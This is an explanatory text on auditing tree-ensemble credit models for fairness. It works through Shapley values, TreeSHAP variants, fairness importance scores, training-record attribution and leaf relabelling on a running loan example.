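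The forest's mistake comes from how trees predict where there is little data. If two features nearly always rise together, the records lie along a diagonal, with almost none where one feature is high and the other low. A tree still makes a prediction there by extending a leaf from one end of the diagonal. Some trees extend a leaf from the high end and others from the low end, so their average changes with both features, even if only one affects the outcome. In a smaller simulation where the outcome depended only on $x_1$, the forest made $x_2$ look important too.

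In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli, Rudin and colleagues calculated what the score should have been. They used the true rule and allowed only shuffled values that could plausibly occur with a record's other values.

| Features | Correct score, no correlation | Correct score, $x_1$ and $x_2$ correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.1667 | 0.0332 |
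| $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ | 0.1667 | 0.1756 |

By this standard, the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ should cut the importance of $x_1$ by four-fifths, because $x_1$ adds little information once $x_2$ is known. The ordinary score barely changed for linear models and neural networks, and it rose for forests. Restricting the shuffling brought the scores close to the correct values, although the forest scores varied more.

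In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) proposed a similar remedy, a conditional way of shuffling to reduce the bias towards correlated features. A developer can also remove a feature, retrain the model and measure the loss in accuracy. All these methods need either a retrained model or a model of how the features depend on one another.

If two features carry nearly the same information, a model can use either one in place of the other, so both may get importance scores close to zero even when the model relies heavily on the information they share. An auditor who removed only sex from a model that also had a close proxy for sex might see no loss of accuracy and wrongly conclude that the model did not need information about sex. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling such features together and then retraining the model.

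All these scores measure how a feature affects accuracy, so we cannot use them to tell whether the feature helps or harms a particular group. Other scores measure a feature's effect on fairness directly.

### Dividing up one person's result

A refused applicant wants to know about her own case, which an average over 200 people cannot tell her. Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about how to share a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the difference between her result and the average one. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, feature $i$ receives

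$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The value $v(S)$ is the model's average output when we know only the features in the set $S$. The bracket is the change in that average when we also learn feature $i$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

With two features there are only two orders. We count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. One applicant has a low income and a southern postcode, and her result is 0. The average over all 200 applicants is 0.725, so her two credits must add up to −0.725. If we reveal her income first, we fix a low income and draw the postcode from all 200 applicants. Half the results are approvals, so the average falls to 0.5 and income gets −0.225. Revealing her postcode then lowers it to 0, so postcode gets −0.5. In the other order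 the two credits swap, so each feature averages −0.3625.

Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only way to share a payoff that satisfies four conditions. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) explains these conditions by comparing credits to salaries. The salaries add up to the company's total gain, equally productive employees earn the same, and an employee who contributes nothing earns nothing. Someone who works for two companies earns the sum of what each would pay separately.

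The same credits can be calculated by comparing the applicant with each of the 200 people in turn and averaging the results.

| Compared with an applicant who has | Number of people | Credit to income | Credit to postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, north | 55 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| High income, south | 45 | −1 | 0 |
| Low income, north | 45 | 0 | −1 |
| Low income, south | 55 | 0 | 0 |

She lost the loan entirely because of her income when compared with a high-income southerner, but entirely because of her postcode when compared with a low-income northerner. The split is equal, at −0.3625, because the data happen to contain 45 people of each kind, so a lender with different customers would get different credits from the same tree.

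### Why TreeSHAP is fast

With 100 features, the formula has terms for about $10^{30}$ subsets. Lundberg and colleagues avoided computing each term with TreeSHAP, an algorithm that explained an ensemble of 1,000 trees, each ten levels deep and using 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

Two shortcuts make this possible. The salary rule about two companies means that the Shapley values of a sum of trees are the sums of each tree's Shapley values, so the program can handle one tree at a time. Within each tree, it goes through the branches once, tracking what share of the feature subsets of each size would lead to each leaf, instead of trying each subset separately. Together, the shortcuts reduce the running time for $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves, $D$ levels and $M$ features from the order of $TL2^M$ to the order of $TLD^2$.

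The hardness result of Bassan and colleagues does not contradict this, because it concerns the class that wins the vote, not the trees' total score. A vote applies a cut-off to the total, so the credits cannot be worked out tree by tree. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that Shapley values can be computed quickly for the score but are hard to compute for the vote.

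The hardness proof relies on majority voting. In its construction, each of $m$ trees votes yes only if its own condition of a logic puzzle holds and an extra feature is present. Another $m-1$ trees always vote no, so a majority requires all $m$ to vote yes. The extra feature earns credit only if some combination of the other features satisfies every condition, and deciding whether such a combination exists is a standard NP-complete problem. So even determining whether a feature gets any credit can be computationally hard.

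A feature's relative importance can also differ between the score and the decision. The lender's boosted ensemble subtracts 0.21 for a low income and 0.144 for a southern postcode. These contributions are also the Shapley values of the score, because each tree uses one feature and its outputs average zero. By this measure, income counts for about 46% more than postcode. But the ensemble makes the same decisions as the single tree, so the Shapley values of the refusal are −0.3625 for both features. A lender that ranks its reasons by TreeSHAP is ranking contributions to a score (often on the log-odds scale), but an applicant may reasonably care more about whether she reached the cut-off.

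### Two versions of TreeSHAP

There are two common ways to handle the unknown features, those outside $S$, when calculating $v(S)$. Interventional Shapley values draw them from everybody, regardless of the known features, as in the calculation above. Conditional Shapley values average only over people who share the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent.

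Conditional values are much harder to compute. Marzouk and colleagues list them as NP-hard, even for a single tree, when they come from real records, in which features depend on one another. The original version of TreeSHAP, now called path-dependent, takes a shortcut. When it reaches a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training records that went each way.

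In the lender's tree, this method gives the correct conditional average for income but not for postcode. If the program is given only the applicant's low income, it follows the low-income branch, where 45 of 100 people live in the north, and correctly gets 0.45. If it is given only her southern postcode, it reaches the income split before it can use the postcode. It therefore weights the two income branches equally, because 100 people went each way, and gets 0.5. The correct average is again 0.45, because only 45 of the 100 southern applicants have high incomes.

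| Version | Credit to income | Credit to postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, either tree | −0.3625 | −0.3625 |
| Conditional, either tree | −0.3625 | −0.3625 |
| Path-dependent, income on top | −0.3875 | −0.3375 |
| Path-dependent, postcode on top | −0.3375 | −0.3875 |

Interventional and conditional Shapley values attribute the refusal equally to the two features here, and both depend only on the tree's decisions. Path-dependent TreeSHAP attributes more of it to whichever feature the tree splits on first. If the lender used this method to order the reasons in a refusal letter, the same applicant, refused under the same rule, would see income listed first with one tree and postcode first with the other.

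Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* that this can happen in general. They worked at Discover Financial Services, an American card company that has to give reasons for refusing credit. They constructed two trees that compute the same function but split on different features first. The first splits were almost equally good, so a training algorithm could easily have produced either tree. Under path-dependent TreeSHAP, the top-ranked feature differed between the two trees for at least 27% of cases, while the interventional values were identical. More data would not fix this, because the path-dependent values do not converge to either the interventional or the conditional values as the training set grows.

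The version a developer uses may depend on a default setting they never checked. According to Laberge and Pequignot, the SHAP software uses the interventional version by default whenever the developer supplies a set of reference records. This version takes longer with more reference records, and its documentation recommends only 100 to 1,000, which leaves room for sampling error. If the lender drew 100 reference people at random from a large population like the one in the table, the credits for income and postcode would typically differ by about 0.05 through chance alone, which is as large as the path-dependent error.

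### Credit for a group the model never sees

Suppose an auditor adds the applicant's group to the list of features and computes its Shapley values. The tree never uses group, so the interventional and path-dependent values are both exactly zero for all 200 applicants. A lender could truthfully publish a chart showing that group has no influence on any decision, even though the lender approves 90% of group A and 55% of group B.

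Conditional Shapley values, by contrast, assign credit to group for the information it carries, even though the tree doesn't use it. Learning that someone is in B lowers their chance of approval from 0.725 to 0.55, because people in B more often have low incomes and live in the south.

| Applicants | Interventional credit to group | Conditional credit to group |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, group A | 0 | +0.13 |
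| Refused, group B | 0 | −0.10 |
| Average over all of A | 0 | +0.085 |
| Average over all of B | 0 | −0.085 |

The average conditional Shapley values differ in the right direction, but by only 0.17, about half of the real gap of 0.35. The values for income and postcode account for the rest. The interventional values are zero, so they do not reflect the gap.

Researchers disagree about whether a feature the model does not use should get credit. Filom and colleagues note that giving it credit breaks a rule others have proposed for methods that assign credit. They describe interventional values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data. In a fairness audit, interventional values can make a proxy look like an ordinary business factor, while conditional values can make a lender appear to use ethnicity when it does not.

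A feature that the model does use can also get credit for a decision it did not affect. For example, the tree approves a high-income applicant from the south and would have approved her with any postcode. The interventional value for her postcode is still −0.1125, because a southern postcode lowers the average prediction when income is not yet fixed. If the tree split on sex instead of postcode, the chart would show her sex counting against her even though her decision passed the flip test. An auditor who wants to know whether an attribute changed a particular decision should run the flip test, which needs only one extra query.

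### The case for Shapley values

Defenders of Shapley values can accept most of these examples, but would probably argue first that the alternatives are worse. In the fever and cough example, when the model starts to rely more on cough, the Shapley value of cough for someone with both symptoms rises from 30 to 35, while that of fever stays at 30. Lundberg and colleagues prove that, once one has decided how to treat unknown features, no other additive method combines this kind of consistency with two other reasonable properties. They also asked 34 people recruited online to divide the 60-point rise in risk in the original tree between the two symptoms. Most often, people split it equally, as Shapley values do. This is modest support, because it shows what people find natural in a tree with two features, not what helps them check a large ensemble.

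Defenders can also say that the path-dependent results come from a shortcut rather than from Shapley values themselves, and that a developer can avoid them by choosing the interventional version. Trees are also fairly well protected from the impossible people that this version creates. Borgonovo and colleagues explained a linear regression of Boston house prices and found a Shapley value of 448 for the property tax rate of a house worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars). The calculation included made-up houses with predicted prices as low as −1,000. Their random forest was much less affected in the same tests, because a forest averages outcomes from its training records and so cannot predict a price far outside the range of prices in those records.

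The right way to compute Shapley values depends on the question being asked. Sarpong and Commey give an example in which two methods both split the credit equally between two features when the reference point is zero for both, but moving the reference point gives all the credit to one feature. Neither result is wrong, and they conclude that credits are meaningful only relative to stated assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. An auditor can choose the reference point to suit the audit, for instance by comparing refused applicants in B with approved applicants in A to see which features account for the difference. Because the credits add up, someone with group labels can also use them to divide an approval gap among the features.

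This is a good reply for an auditor who has the model and the data and can choose the comparison. It helps much less if the auditor has only a chart from the lender, who will have chosen the version, the reference group and whether to explain scores or decisions. These choices matter in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

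Readers may not notice such disagreements even when shown the conflicting explanations. *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a trial at Achmea, a large Dutch insurer, which used 100 random forests of 500 trees each to flag suspicious sick-leave policies. The researchers showed five fraud experts explanations from three methods, none of them Shapley values: credit assigned to features along each tree's path, plots of how the prediction changed with each feature, and extracted rules. Each method identified different features as important. The experts trusted the explanations even when the researchers tried to provoke doubts, and they drew some conclusions about the causes of fraud, which none of the methods had measured.

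## Can unequal outcomes be traced to particular splits, features or records?

An auditor who finds a gap in approvals usually wants to know which part of the model produces it, so that the lender can justify or change that part. With a single small tree, the auditor can prune it and see how the gap changes.

If the lender's tree had only its income split, it would approve all high-income applicants and refuse the rest, since 48% of low-income applicants repay. That rule approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 0.20. Adding the postcode split also approves the 45 low-income northerners, 30 of whom belong to A, and raises the gap to 0.35. The income split therefore accounts for 0.20 of the gap and the postcode split for 0.15.

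The arithmetic is exact, but it depends on the order of the splits. Another tree could make the same 200 decisions but split on postcode first. After that split, 52.5% of the southerners repay, which is still a majority, so a tree that stopped there would approve everybody and have no gap. The income split among southerners then produces the whole 0.35 gap, so an auditor given this tree would blame income alone.

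Cutting back one split at a time does not work on an ensemble. Suppose the lender used a forest of 500 copies of its tree, decided by majority vote. If the auditor removes the postcode split from one copy, the other 499 outvote it and no decision changes. The same is true of every other copy, so each postcode split seems to contribute nothing when tested alone. But if the auditor removes the split from 251 copies at once, the gap drops to 0.20. Real forests are even harder to audit because their trees differ. One may split on postcode, another on the nearest branch and a third on years at the same address, and all of these may carry some of the same information about group membership.

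### A fairness score for each feature

Little, Lina and Allen (2023), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores for Interpreting Tree-Based Methods and Surrogates*, proposed adding up the effects of all the splits that use a feature. Their Fair Feature Importance Score copies the form of impurity importance, but replaces impurity with a measure of the gap between groups:

$$\text{score}_j=\sum_{t\,\text{ splits on }\,j} w_t\,\big[\text{Bias}(\text{lev}(t))-\text{Bias}(c(t))\big].$$

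Here $w_t$ is the share of records that reach node $t$, and $c(t)$ is the pair of nodes just below $t$. The level $\text{lev}(t)$ is the pair made up of $t$ and its sibling, the other node produced by the same split. The bias of a pair is the absolute difference between the two groups' average predictions for the people in that pair. A negative score is meant to show that a feature makes the model less fair, and a positive score that the feature makes the model fairer.

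The formula compares pairs of sibling nodes because everyone in a single node gets the same prediction, which makes the difference between groups inside it always zero. The root node has no sibling, so the bias of its level counts as zero.

The formula uses predicted probabilities, such as the 48% repayment rate of low-income applicants, instead of final decisions. In the postcode-first tree, the first split produces nodes with repayment rates of 85.5% and 52.5%. Both lead to approval, so a score based on decisions would show no harm from the split.

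In the lender's tree, the income split gives predictions of 0.90 and 0.48. The average prediction is 0.732 for A and 0.648 for B, so the bias rises from 0 to 0.084 and the income split's score is −0.084. The postcode split applies to half the applicants. Among them, the average prediction after the split is 0.655 for A and 0.364 for B, a bias of 0.291, so the postcode split's score is half of (0.084 − 0.291), or −0.103. Little and colleagues then rescale the scores so that their absolute values add up to one.

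| Tree | Income | Postcode | Income, rescaled | Postcode, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | −0.084 | −0.103 | −0.45 | −0.55 |
| Postcode first | +0.014 | −0.165 | +0.08 | −0.92 |

Income changes from a harmful feature to a slightly helpful one, although the two trees make identical decisions. The positive score is also wrong within the postcode-first tree, where the income split widens the overall gap in predicted repayment from 0.165 to 0.216. The score is positive because the formula compares the gap among all applicants before the split (0.165) with the gap among only southerners after it (0.136). A split unrelated to group would also score well in that position, even though it would leave the overall gap unchanged.

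### How well the score works

Little and colleagues tested the score on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. Each data set had 1,000 people, about a fifth of them in one group, and 12 features. These were related to both the outcome and the group, to the group only, to the outcome only, or to neither. They grew single trees, boosted ensembles and random forests on data generated by three types of rule, one of which included interactions between features. In every case, the features related to group got negative scores and the others got positive scores. Features related only to group scored close to zero in single trees and boosted ensembles, which rarely split on them. Their scores were clearly below zero in random forests, because the random choice of features forces some trees to use them.

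They also applied the score to five well-known data sets. When the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, being married was among the most useful features for accuracy and also had a strongly negative fairness score for gender. In the COMPAS data, the same was true of having more than three prior offences, this time for race. When the researchers switched from an ordinary neural network to one trained to reduce bias on the income data, accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.80, their fairness measure rose from 0.83 to 0.92, and the score for marriage moved towards zero. (They computed the scores for both networks from surrogate trees.)

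These results are plausible and agree with earlier studies, but nobody knows the correct scores for real data. The simulations are better evidence that the score can pick out features related to group. They do not solve the problem with the loan trees, where both features are related to group and the score depends on which comes first. The published version, *Fair Feature Importance Scores for Interpreting Decision Trees* (2024), uses the same formula under a new name, FairTreeFIS.

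For an ensemble, Little and colleagues average each feature's score over the trees. If half the trees in a forest looked like the lender's and half split on postcode first, income would score −0.035 on average, which is not its score in either kind of tree. The average also doesn't show which group the gap favours, because each bias is an absolute value. Suppose one tree favours A by 0.1 and another favours B by 0.1. Both trees have negative scores, but if the forest averages their predictions, the two gaps cancel.

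Boosting makes this worse because later trees are trained to correct earlier ones. A tree that narrows the ensemble's gap by raising B's scores would still look biased when measured alone. A tree's first split can never get a positive score, because the formula sets the bias above it to zero, so if every tree in the ensemble has only one split, no feature can score above zero.

### Removing or shuffling a feature

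Another approach ignores an ensemble's splits and measures the whole model's gap with and without a feature. In *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026) remove the feature or shuffle its values, then retrain the model. This works with any kind of model, but it needs a new model for each feature. To save time, they train 2,000 small forests, each on a random fifth of the records and a random fifth of the features. They compare the average gap of the forests that lacked a given feature with the average gap of all the forests.

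On the income data, being recorded as a husband contributed most to the gap between men and women. Weekly working hours contributed to both the gap and accuracy. On the German credit data, the length and size of the loan improved accuracy without widening the gap.

In the loan example, if the lender removes postcode and retrains, the tree's gap of 0.35 falls by 0.15. If the lender removes income instead, the new tree approves everyone, which eliminates the gap but doubles the error rate to 31%. By this measure, income is a much worse feature than postcode. An auditor has to read the fairness score alongside the loss in accuracy, because the score alone would lead to the odd conclusion that a lender should ignore income and keep postcode.

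An auditor can also shuffle a feature without retraining, as in ordinary permutation importance. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, uses such scores as explanations. It shuffles each column several times and records the average and spread of the change in a fairness measure, such as the difference in true positive rates. For the lender's tree, shuffling postcode lowers the approval gap by an average of 0.25, and shuffling income by 0.10. Retraining ranks the two features in the opposite order.

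Shuffling a feature without retraining shows how much the present model relies on it, while retraining shows what would happen if the lender stopped collecting it. Here too, features that carry the same information about group membership can hide each other's contributions, so Little and colleagues suggest shuffling them together.

### Dividing the gap with Shapley values

None of these scores has to add up to the gap, but Shapley values can be made to do so. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, changed the quantity to be shared out from the model's accuracy to its unfairness. For the approval gap, their method comes to the same thing as averaging each feature's ordinary Shapley values within each group and subtracting:

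$$\Phi_i=\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{x\in A}\phi_i(x)-\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{x\in B}\phi_i(x),\qquad \sum_i\Phi_i=\text{gap}.$$

For the lender's tree, using the interventional version, income's contribution averages +0.05 in A and −0.05 in B, and postcode's averages +0.125 and −0.125. Income therefore adds 0.10 to the gap and postcode adds 0.25. Unlike the fairness score, these amounts are the same for both versions of the tree.

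| Method | Gap due to income | Gap due to postcode | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut back the tree, income first | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Cut back the tree, postcode first | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Remove the feature and retrain | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Shuffle the feature | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Shapley values | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Shuffling happens to give the same numbers as the Shapley values here, but it will not always do so. Begley and colleagues also divide other fairness measures among the features, and the choice of measure can change each feature's share. Among people who would repay, the gap in approvals is 0.14. With the same 200 reference people, postcode contributes 0.17 and income contributes −0.03, so income now seems to narrow the gap slightly. This is because a high income helps southerners most, and most southerners are in B.

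The main advantage of this method is that shifting shares of the gap from one feature to another can't make the total gap look smaller. Earlier research had shown that a developer can retrain a model so that the protected attribute seems unimportant while its predictions hardly change. Begley and colleagues did this with the income data. The retrained model agreed with the original on more than 98% of test cases, and sex no longer had any share of the gap. But the gap had only fallen from 0.193 to 0.184, because the shares of marital status and family relationship had grown to replace most of the share sex had before.

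The experiment also shows the method's main weakness, which is that a feature's share can move to other features correlated with it. Suppose the lender also records each applicant's nearest branch, and everyone in the south uses a southern branch. A tree that splits on branch instead of postcode makes the same decisions, but the whole 0.25 moves to branch. If half the trees in a forest used postcode and half used branch, and the forest averaged their outputs, each feature would get 0.125. With ten such features, each might get only 0.025, and the auditor could conclude that income, at 0.10, was the main problem. It is safer to add up the shares of features that carry much the same information.

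Researchers have also reached different conclusions about the same data. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) first split an outcome between men and women, then split each part among the features and test statistically whether a feature contributes differently to the two groups. With most of their five related methods, they found that on the income data age and working hours penalised women and marital status penalised men. Begley and colleagues had found that marital status was a major cause of the disparity against women. One possible reason for the difference is that Amri-Jouidel and colleagues drop features from the data, while Begley and colleagues fill them in with other people's values. An auditor should probably not rely on the sign of a feature's share if it changes between reasonable methods.

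### Gaps that cancel

A model can have no overall gap between groups even when individual features contribute large gaps, because those gaps can cancel out. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial that *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) attributes to Lundberg, demonstrates this with simulated credit data. It generates 10,000 people whose true risk of default does not depend on sex, introduces errors into the records, and trains a boosted ensemble of 500 single-split trees to predict default. It then divides the difference in average scores between women and men among the features.

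In one simulation, women's defaults and job histories are both under-reported. The first makes women look safer and the second makes them look riskier. The average scores of men and women are about equal, so an ordinary test of demographic parity detects no disparity. The Shapley values show two large contributions in opposite directions, one from job history and the other from a "brand X purchase score", a feature correlated with sex that the model uses to reproduce the under-reporting of defaults. The errors cancel on average but not for each person, so a woman who has never shopped at brand X gets a worse score than she should.

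*Beyond Demographic Parity* applies this idea in an audit tool, the "Equal Treatment Inspector", which checks whether Shapley values differ between groups. It can therefore flag a model even when its overall rates match across groups. Feature contributions can also cancel because someone has deliberately corrected a model. When Begley and colleagues trained a correction to reduce the gap on the income data, marital status still made a large contribution in the corrected model, but the contributions of sex and family relationship almost exactly offset it.

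### Training records

An auditor may also want to know which of the past cases used for training are responsible for a gap. Surve and Pradhan (2024), in *Example-Based Explanations for Random Forests Using Machine Unlearning*, built a tool called FairDebugger for this purpose. It looks for groups of training records that share a short description, such as "women over 45", and whose removal would make a forest's gap smaller. If $F$ is the forest's gap on test data and $F_T$ is its gap after training without the records $T$, their contribution is

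$$\phi_T=\frac{|F_T|-|F|}{|F|}.$$

A value of −0.5 means that removing the records halves the gap.

Retraining a forest for every possible group of records would take too long, so FairDebugger uses machine unlearning, which updates a trained model as if it had never seen certain records. It relies on a kind of forest that picks its top splits at random, so that they rarely need to change. The forest also stores enough statistics at the lower nodes to rebuild only the affected branches. FairDebugger starts with one-condition descriptions of groups and combines the promising ones into longer ones. It discards groups that are too small, and combinations that contribute less than the groups they came from.

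The table shows the group of records with the largest effect on the demographic parity gap in each of three data sets. The search covered groups that made up 5–15% of the training data.

| Data set | People compared | Records removed | Share of records | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit (1,000 people) | Over and under 45 | Overdrawn account and many dependants | 5.0% | 98% |
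| US income (45,222) | Men and women | Men with bachelor's degrees | 11.7% | 52% |
| New York police stops (72,546) | Two racial groups | All women | 6.5% | 100% |

Accuracy fell only slightly, and on the income data it rose slightly. The tool took about two minutes on the German data and nearly an hour and a half on the police data. It did much worse with predictive parity, which requires that people who get the favourable prediction be equally likely to deserve it across demographic groups. The best group of records reduced the gap in predictive parity by 25% in the German data and only 2% in the income data.

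The German result is hard to interpret. Removing any one of the five best groups of records reduced the gap by 90% or more, although the groups had quite different descriptions, so it makes little sense to call any of them the cause. The tool also tries many groups on a small data set and reports the best, so some will do well by luck, much as features with many categories do under impurity importance. Surve and Pradhan add that the unlearning estimates can be off by up to 25% for groups of this size. An auditor who finds a suspicious group should retrain the model without it, preferably several times with different test data.

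The records responsible for a gap may also be correct. If the lender deleted all 55 low-income southerners from its training data, the remaining low-income applicants would have a repayment rate of 80%. The new tree would approve everybody and the gap would vanish, but only because the lender had deleted the evidence that 43 of those 55 people default. Deleting just the 45 who belong to B would change nothing, since the ten from A repay at the same rate. Surve and Pradhan more cautiously suggest that a data scientist inspect the records for wrong labels or missing kinds of people before deciding what to do.

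*FairSHAP* (2025) uses Shapley values to find the data points that matter most for fairness, then modifies them instead of deleting them. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) searches for groups for whom a model performs worse, and separates systematic errors from errors that only vary more. It does not show which training records caused the worse performance.

### Fair parts and unfair wholes

The fairness of an ensemble is not the average fairness of its trees, so removing the most biased trees may not make outcomes equal. Suppose two trees each approve half of group A and half of group B, so neither has a gap in approval rates. They approve the same people in A but opposite halves of B. If a lender requires both trees to approve, it accepts 50% of A and nobody in B. A majority vote gives the same result if a third tree refuses everyone.

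Gohar, Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning*, found a similar effect in practice. They studied 168 ensembles, mostly from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, on four data sets about income, credit, bank marketing and survival on the Titanic. One ensemble averaged the predictions of several models, including two boosted ensembles, and had a gap of 0.203 between men and women. Dropping the two boosted ensembles reduced the gap to 0.148, although Gohar and colleagues describe both as fair on their own.

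The way an ensemble combines its members can also affect the gap. Another of the ensembles contained a logistic regression, a random forest, a nearest-neighbour model and a single decision tree. The gap was 0.14 when it averaged their probabilities but 0.07 when each had one vote. The single tree, which was the least fair of the four, gave only probabilities of 0 or 1, while the others gave less extreme ones, so it dominated the average and changed 558 of 9,049 predictions. Voting is not always preferable, however, because averaging was somewhat more accurate here, at 83% against 81%, and was fairer in at least one other ensemble.

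Gohar and colleagues traced some of the differences in boosted ensembles to particular splits. On the Titanic data, sex was the most informative feature, so trees split on it first. An ensemble whose trees were limited to two levels was more biased than others of the same type, whose deeper trees had room for more features after sex. This diagnosis of the model is useful, but women on the Titanic were more likely to survive, so a model that predicted equal survival for men and women would be inaccurate.

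Developers should also repeat such comparisons. Gohar and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and found that fairness measures varied more than accuracy, especially on small data sets. On larger data sets, the standard deviation was below 0.02. A drop from 0.203 to 0.148 is much larger than that, but the change from 0.203 to 0.195 when the same ensemble was switched from averages to votes could easily be due to chance.

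### Relabelling leaves

Once an auditor has found the leaves that contribute most to a gap, the lender can change those leaves' decisions without growing a new tree. Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy proposed this for single trees in 2010. *EiFFFeL* (Abebe, Lucchese and Orlando, 2022) describes their method and extends it to random forests. Each leaf's score is the reduction in the gap from reversing its decision, divided by the loss in accuracy. If a leaf approves people and contains a share $a$ of group A and a share $b$ of group B, reversing it lowers the gap by $a-b$. For a leaf that refuses people, the reduction is $b-a$. The loss in accuracy is the difference between the numbers of people in the leaf with each outcome, divided by the total number of people in the dataset.

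| Leaf | New decision | Reduction in the gap | Loss in accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Refuse | 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.5 |
| Low income, north | Refuse | 0.15 | 0.135 | 1.1 |
| Low income, south | Approve | 0.35 | 0.155 | 2.3 |

In the lender's tree, the best choice is to approve low-income southerners, which means approving everybody. A tree with three leaves allows only crude changes like this. A forest has thousands of leaves, and reversing one changes the decision only for people on whom the trees' vote was already close, so the lender can reduce the gap gradually.

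EiFFFeL repeatedly picks the tree with the largest gap. One version reverses the prediction of every leaf in that tree where doing so would reduce the gap, and the other reverses only the leaf with the best score. The process stops when the forest's gap falls below a chosen limit or its accuracy has dropped too far. The table shows results on test data with a gap limit of 0.01 and no limit on the loss of accuracy.

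| Data set (attribute) | Original forest: accuracy, gap | One leaf at a time | One tree at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US income (sex) | 0.85, 0.20 | 0.81, 0.00 | 0.81, 0.01 |
| Bank marketing (age) | 0.82, 0.18 | 0.72, 0.03 | 0.75, 0.01 |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.69, 0.30 | 0.64, 0.04 | 0.44, 0.01 |

On the income data, a limit of 0.15 reduced the gap from 0.20 to 0.12 or less with no measurable loss of accuracy. In the COMPAS result for whole trees, however, the model was right only 44% of the time on a yes-or-no question, which is worse than a coin toss. EiFFFeL usually did better than a forest built only from individually fair trees, which fits Gohar and colleagues' finding that fairness has to be judged for the ensemble as a whole. On the bank data, though, an existing technique that adjusts predictions to equalise error rates did better than EiFFFeL, reducing the gap to 0.04 with no loss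 of accuracy.

Kamiran and colleagues had also tried to prevent the problem during training, by considering how well each split separates the groups as well as the outcomes. Abebe and colleagues built forests from such trees, which helped on the COMPAS data but generally not on the other datasets. They suggest that ordinary training produces more varied trees for relabelling to work on.

### Where a gap arises and why it exists

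These methods locate a gap within a model or its data, but several histories could have produced the same loan table. Wages in the south may be lower and jobs less secure, so people there really do struggle to repay. The lender may have charged southerners higher fees, which caused some of the defaults. Or its staff may have recorded late payments as defaults in the south but not in the north. The tree, postcode's Shapley value of 0.25 and the best leaf to relabel would be the same in each case, but the remedies would differ.

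The SHAP tutorial simulates records that understate women's incomes. Shapley values correctly attribute the resulting gap to reported income, but they would do the same if women really earned less, and the tutorial states that the explanation alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Correcting the records would make the model both fairer and more accurate if they are wrong, but if women really earn less, the lender has to decide how to treat a real difference in risk.

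An auditor can sometimes narrow down the possible causes of unequal outcomes by adding the protected attribute to an experimental copy of the model. In the simulation with two offsetting errors, adding sex as a feature shifted all of the brand X score's contribution to sex, while job history's contribution did not change. The tutorial concludes that the brand X contribution came from wrong labels (the missing defaults) and the job history contribution from a wrongly measured feature. This worked because the simulation was built so that sex had no effect on true risk. With real borrowers, a contribution from sex might also reflect a difference in risk that the other features do not capture.

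Dividing a disparity among features also ignores possible causal relationships between them, as *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview of the field, points out. If living in the south makes it harder to find a well-paid job, some of the 0.10 attributed to income is an effect of postcode. An auditor could use a causal model to reassign that part to postcode, but would have to defend the model with evidence from outside the lender's records, such as data on local wages or on people who moved.

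After correctly identifying the features behind a gap, an auditor still has to decide what to do about them. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues compare a feature that helps both men and women, but men more, with one that helps men and harms women. Reducing the influence of either narrows the gap, but reducing the first feature's influence lowers both groups' approval rates, while reducing the second's raises women's rate and lowers men's. A feature's share of the gap does not distinguish these cases, so the auditor also needs to look at its effect on each group separately.

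## Can it be proved that a tree ensemble treats similar people alike?

An auditor can run the flip test on every applicant in a lender's files, but even if none of their decisions change, the next applicant's might. With a tree model, a computer can sometimes determine whether any possible applicant's decision would change, including applicants with combinations of features that nobody in the files has.

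### Why proof is possible

Because a tree ensemble has a finite number of boxes and gives everyone in a box the same output, a computer can compare boxes instead of people. It looks for two boxes with opposite decisions where a person in one could differ from a person in the other only in the protected attribute. Finding such a pair shows that the model fails the flip test for somebody, and proving that none exists shows that it passes for everybody.

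The lender's tree has two boxes for approval and one for refusal, so there are two pairs to check. The high-income box and the refusal box require different incomes. The box for low-income northerners and the refusal box require different postcodes. This proves that changing only a person's group cannot change the tree's decision.

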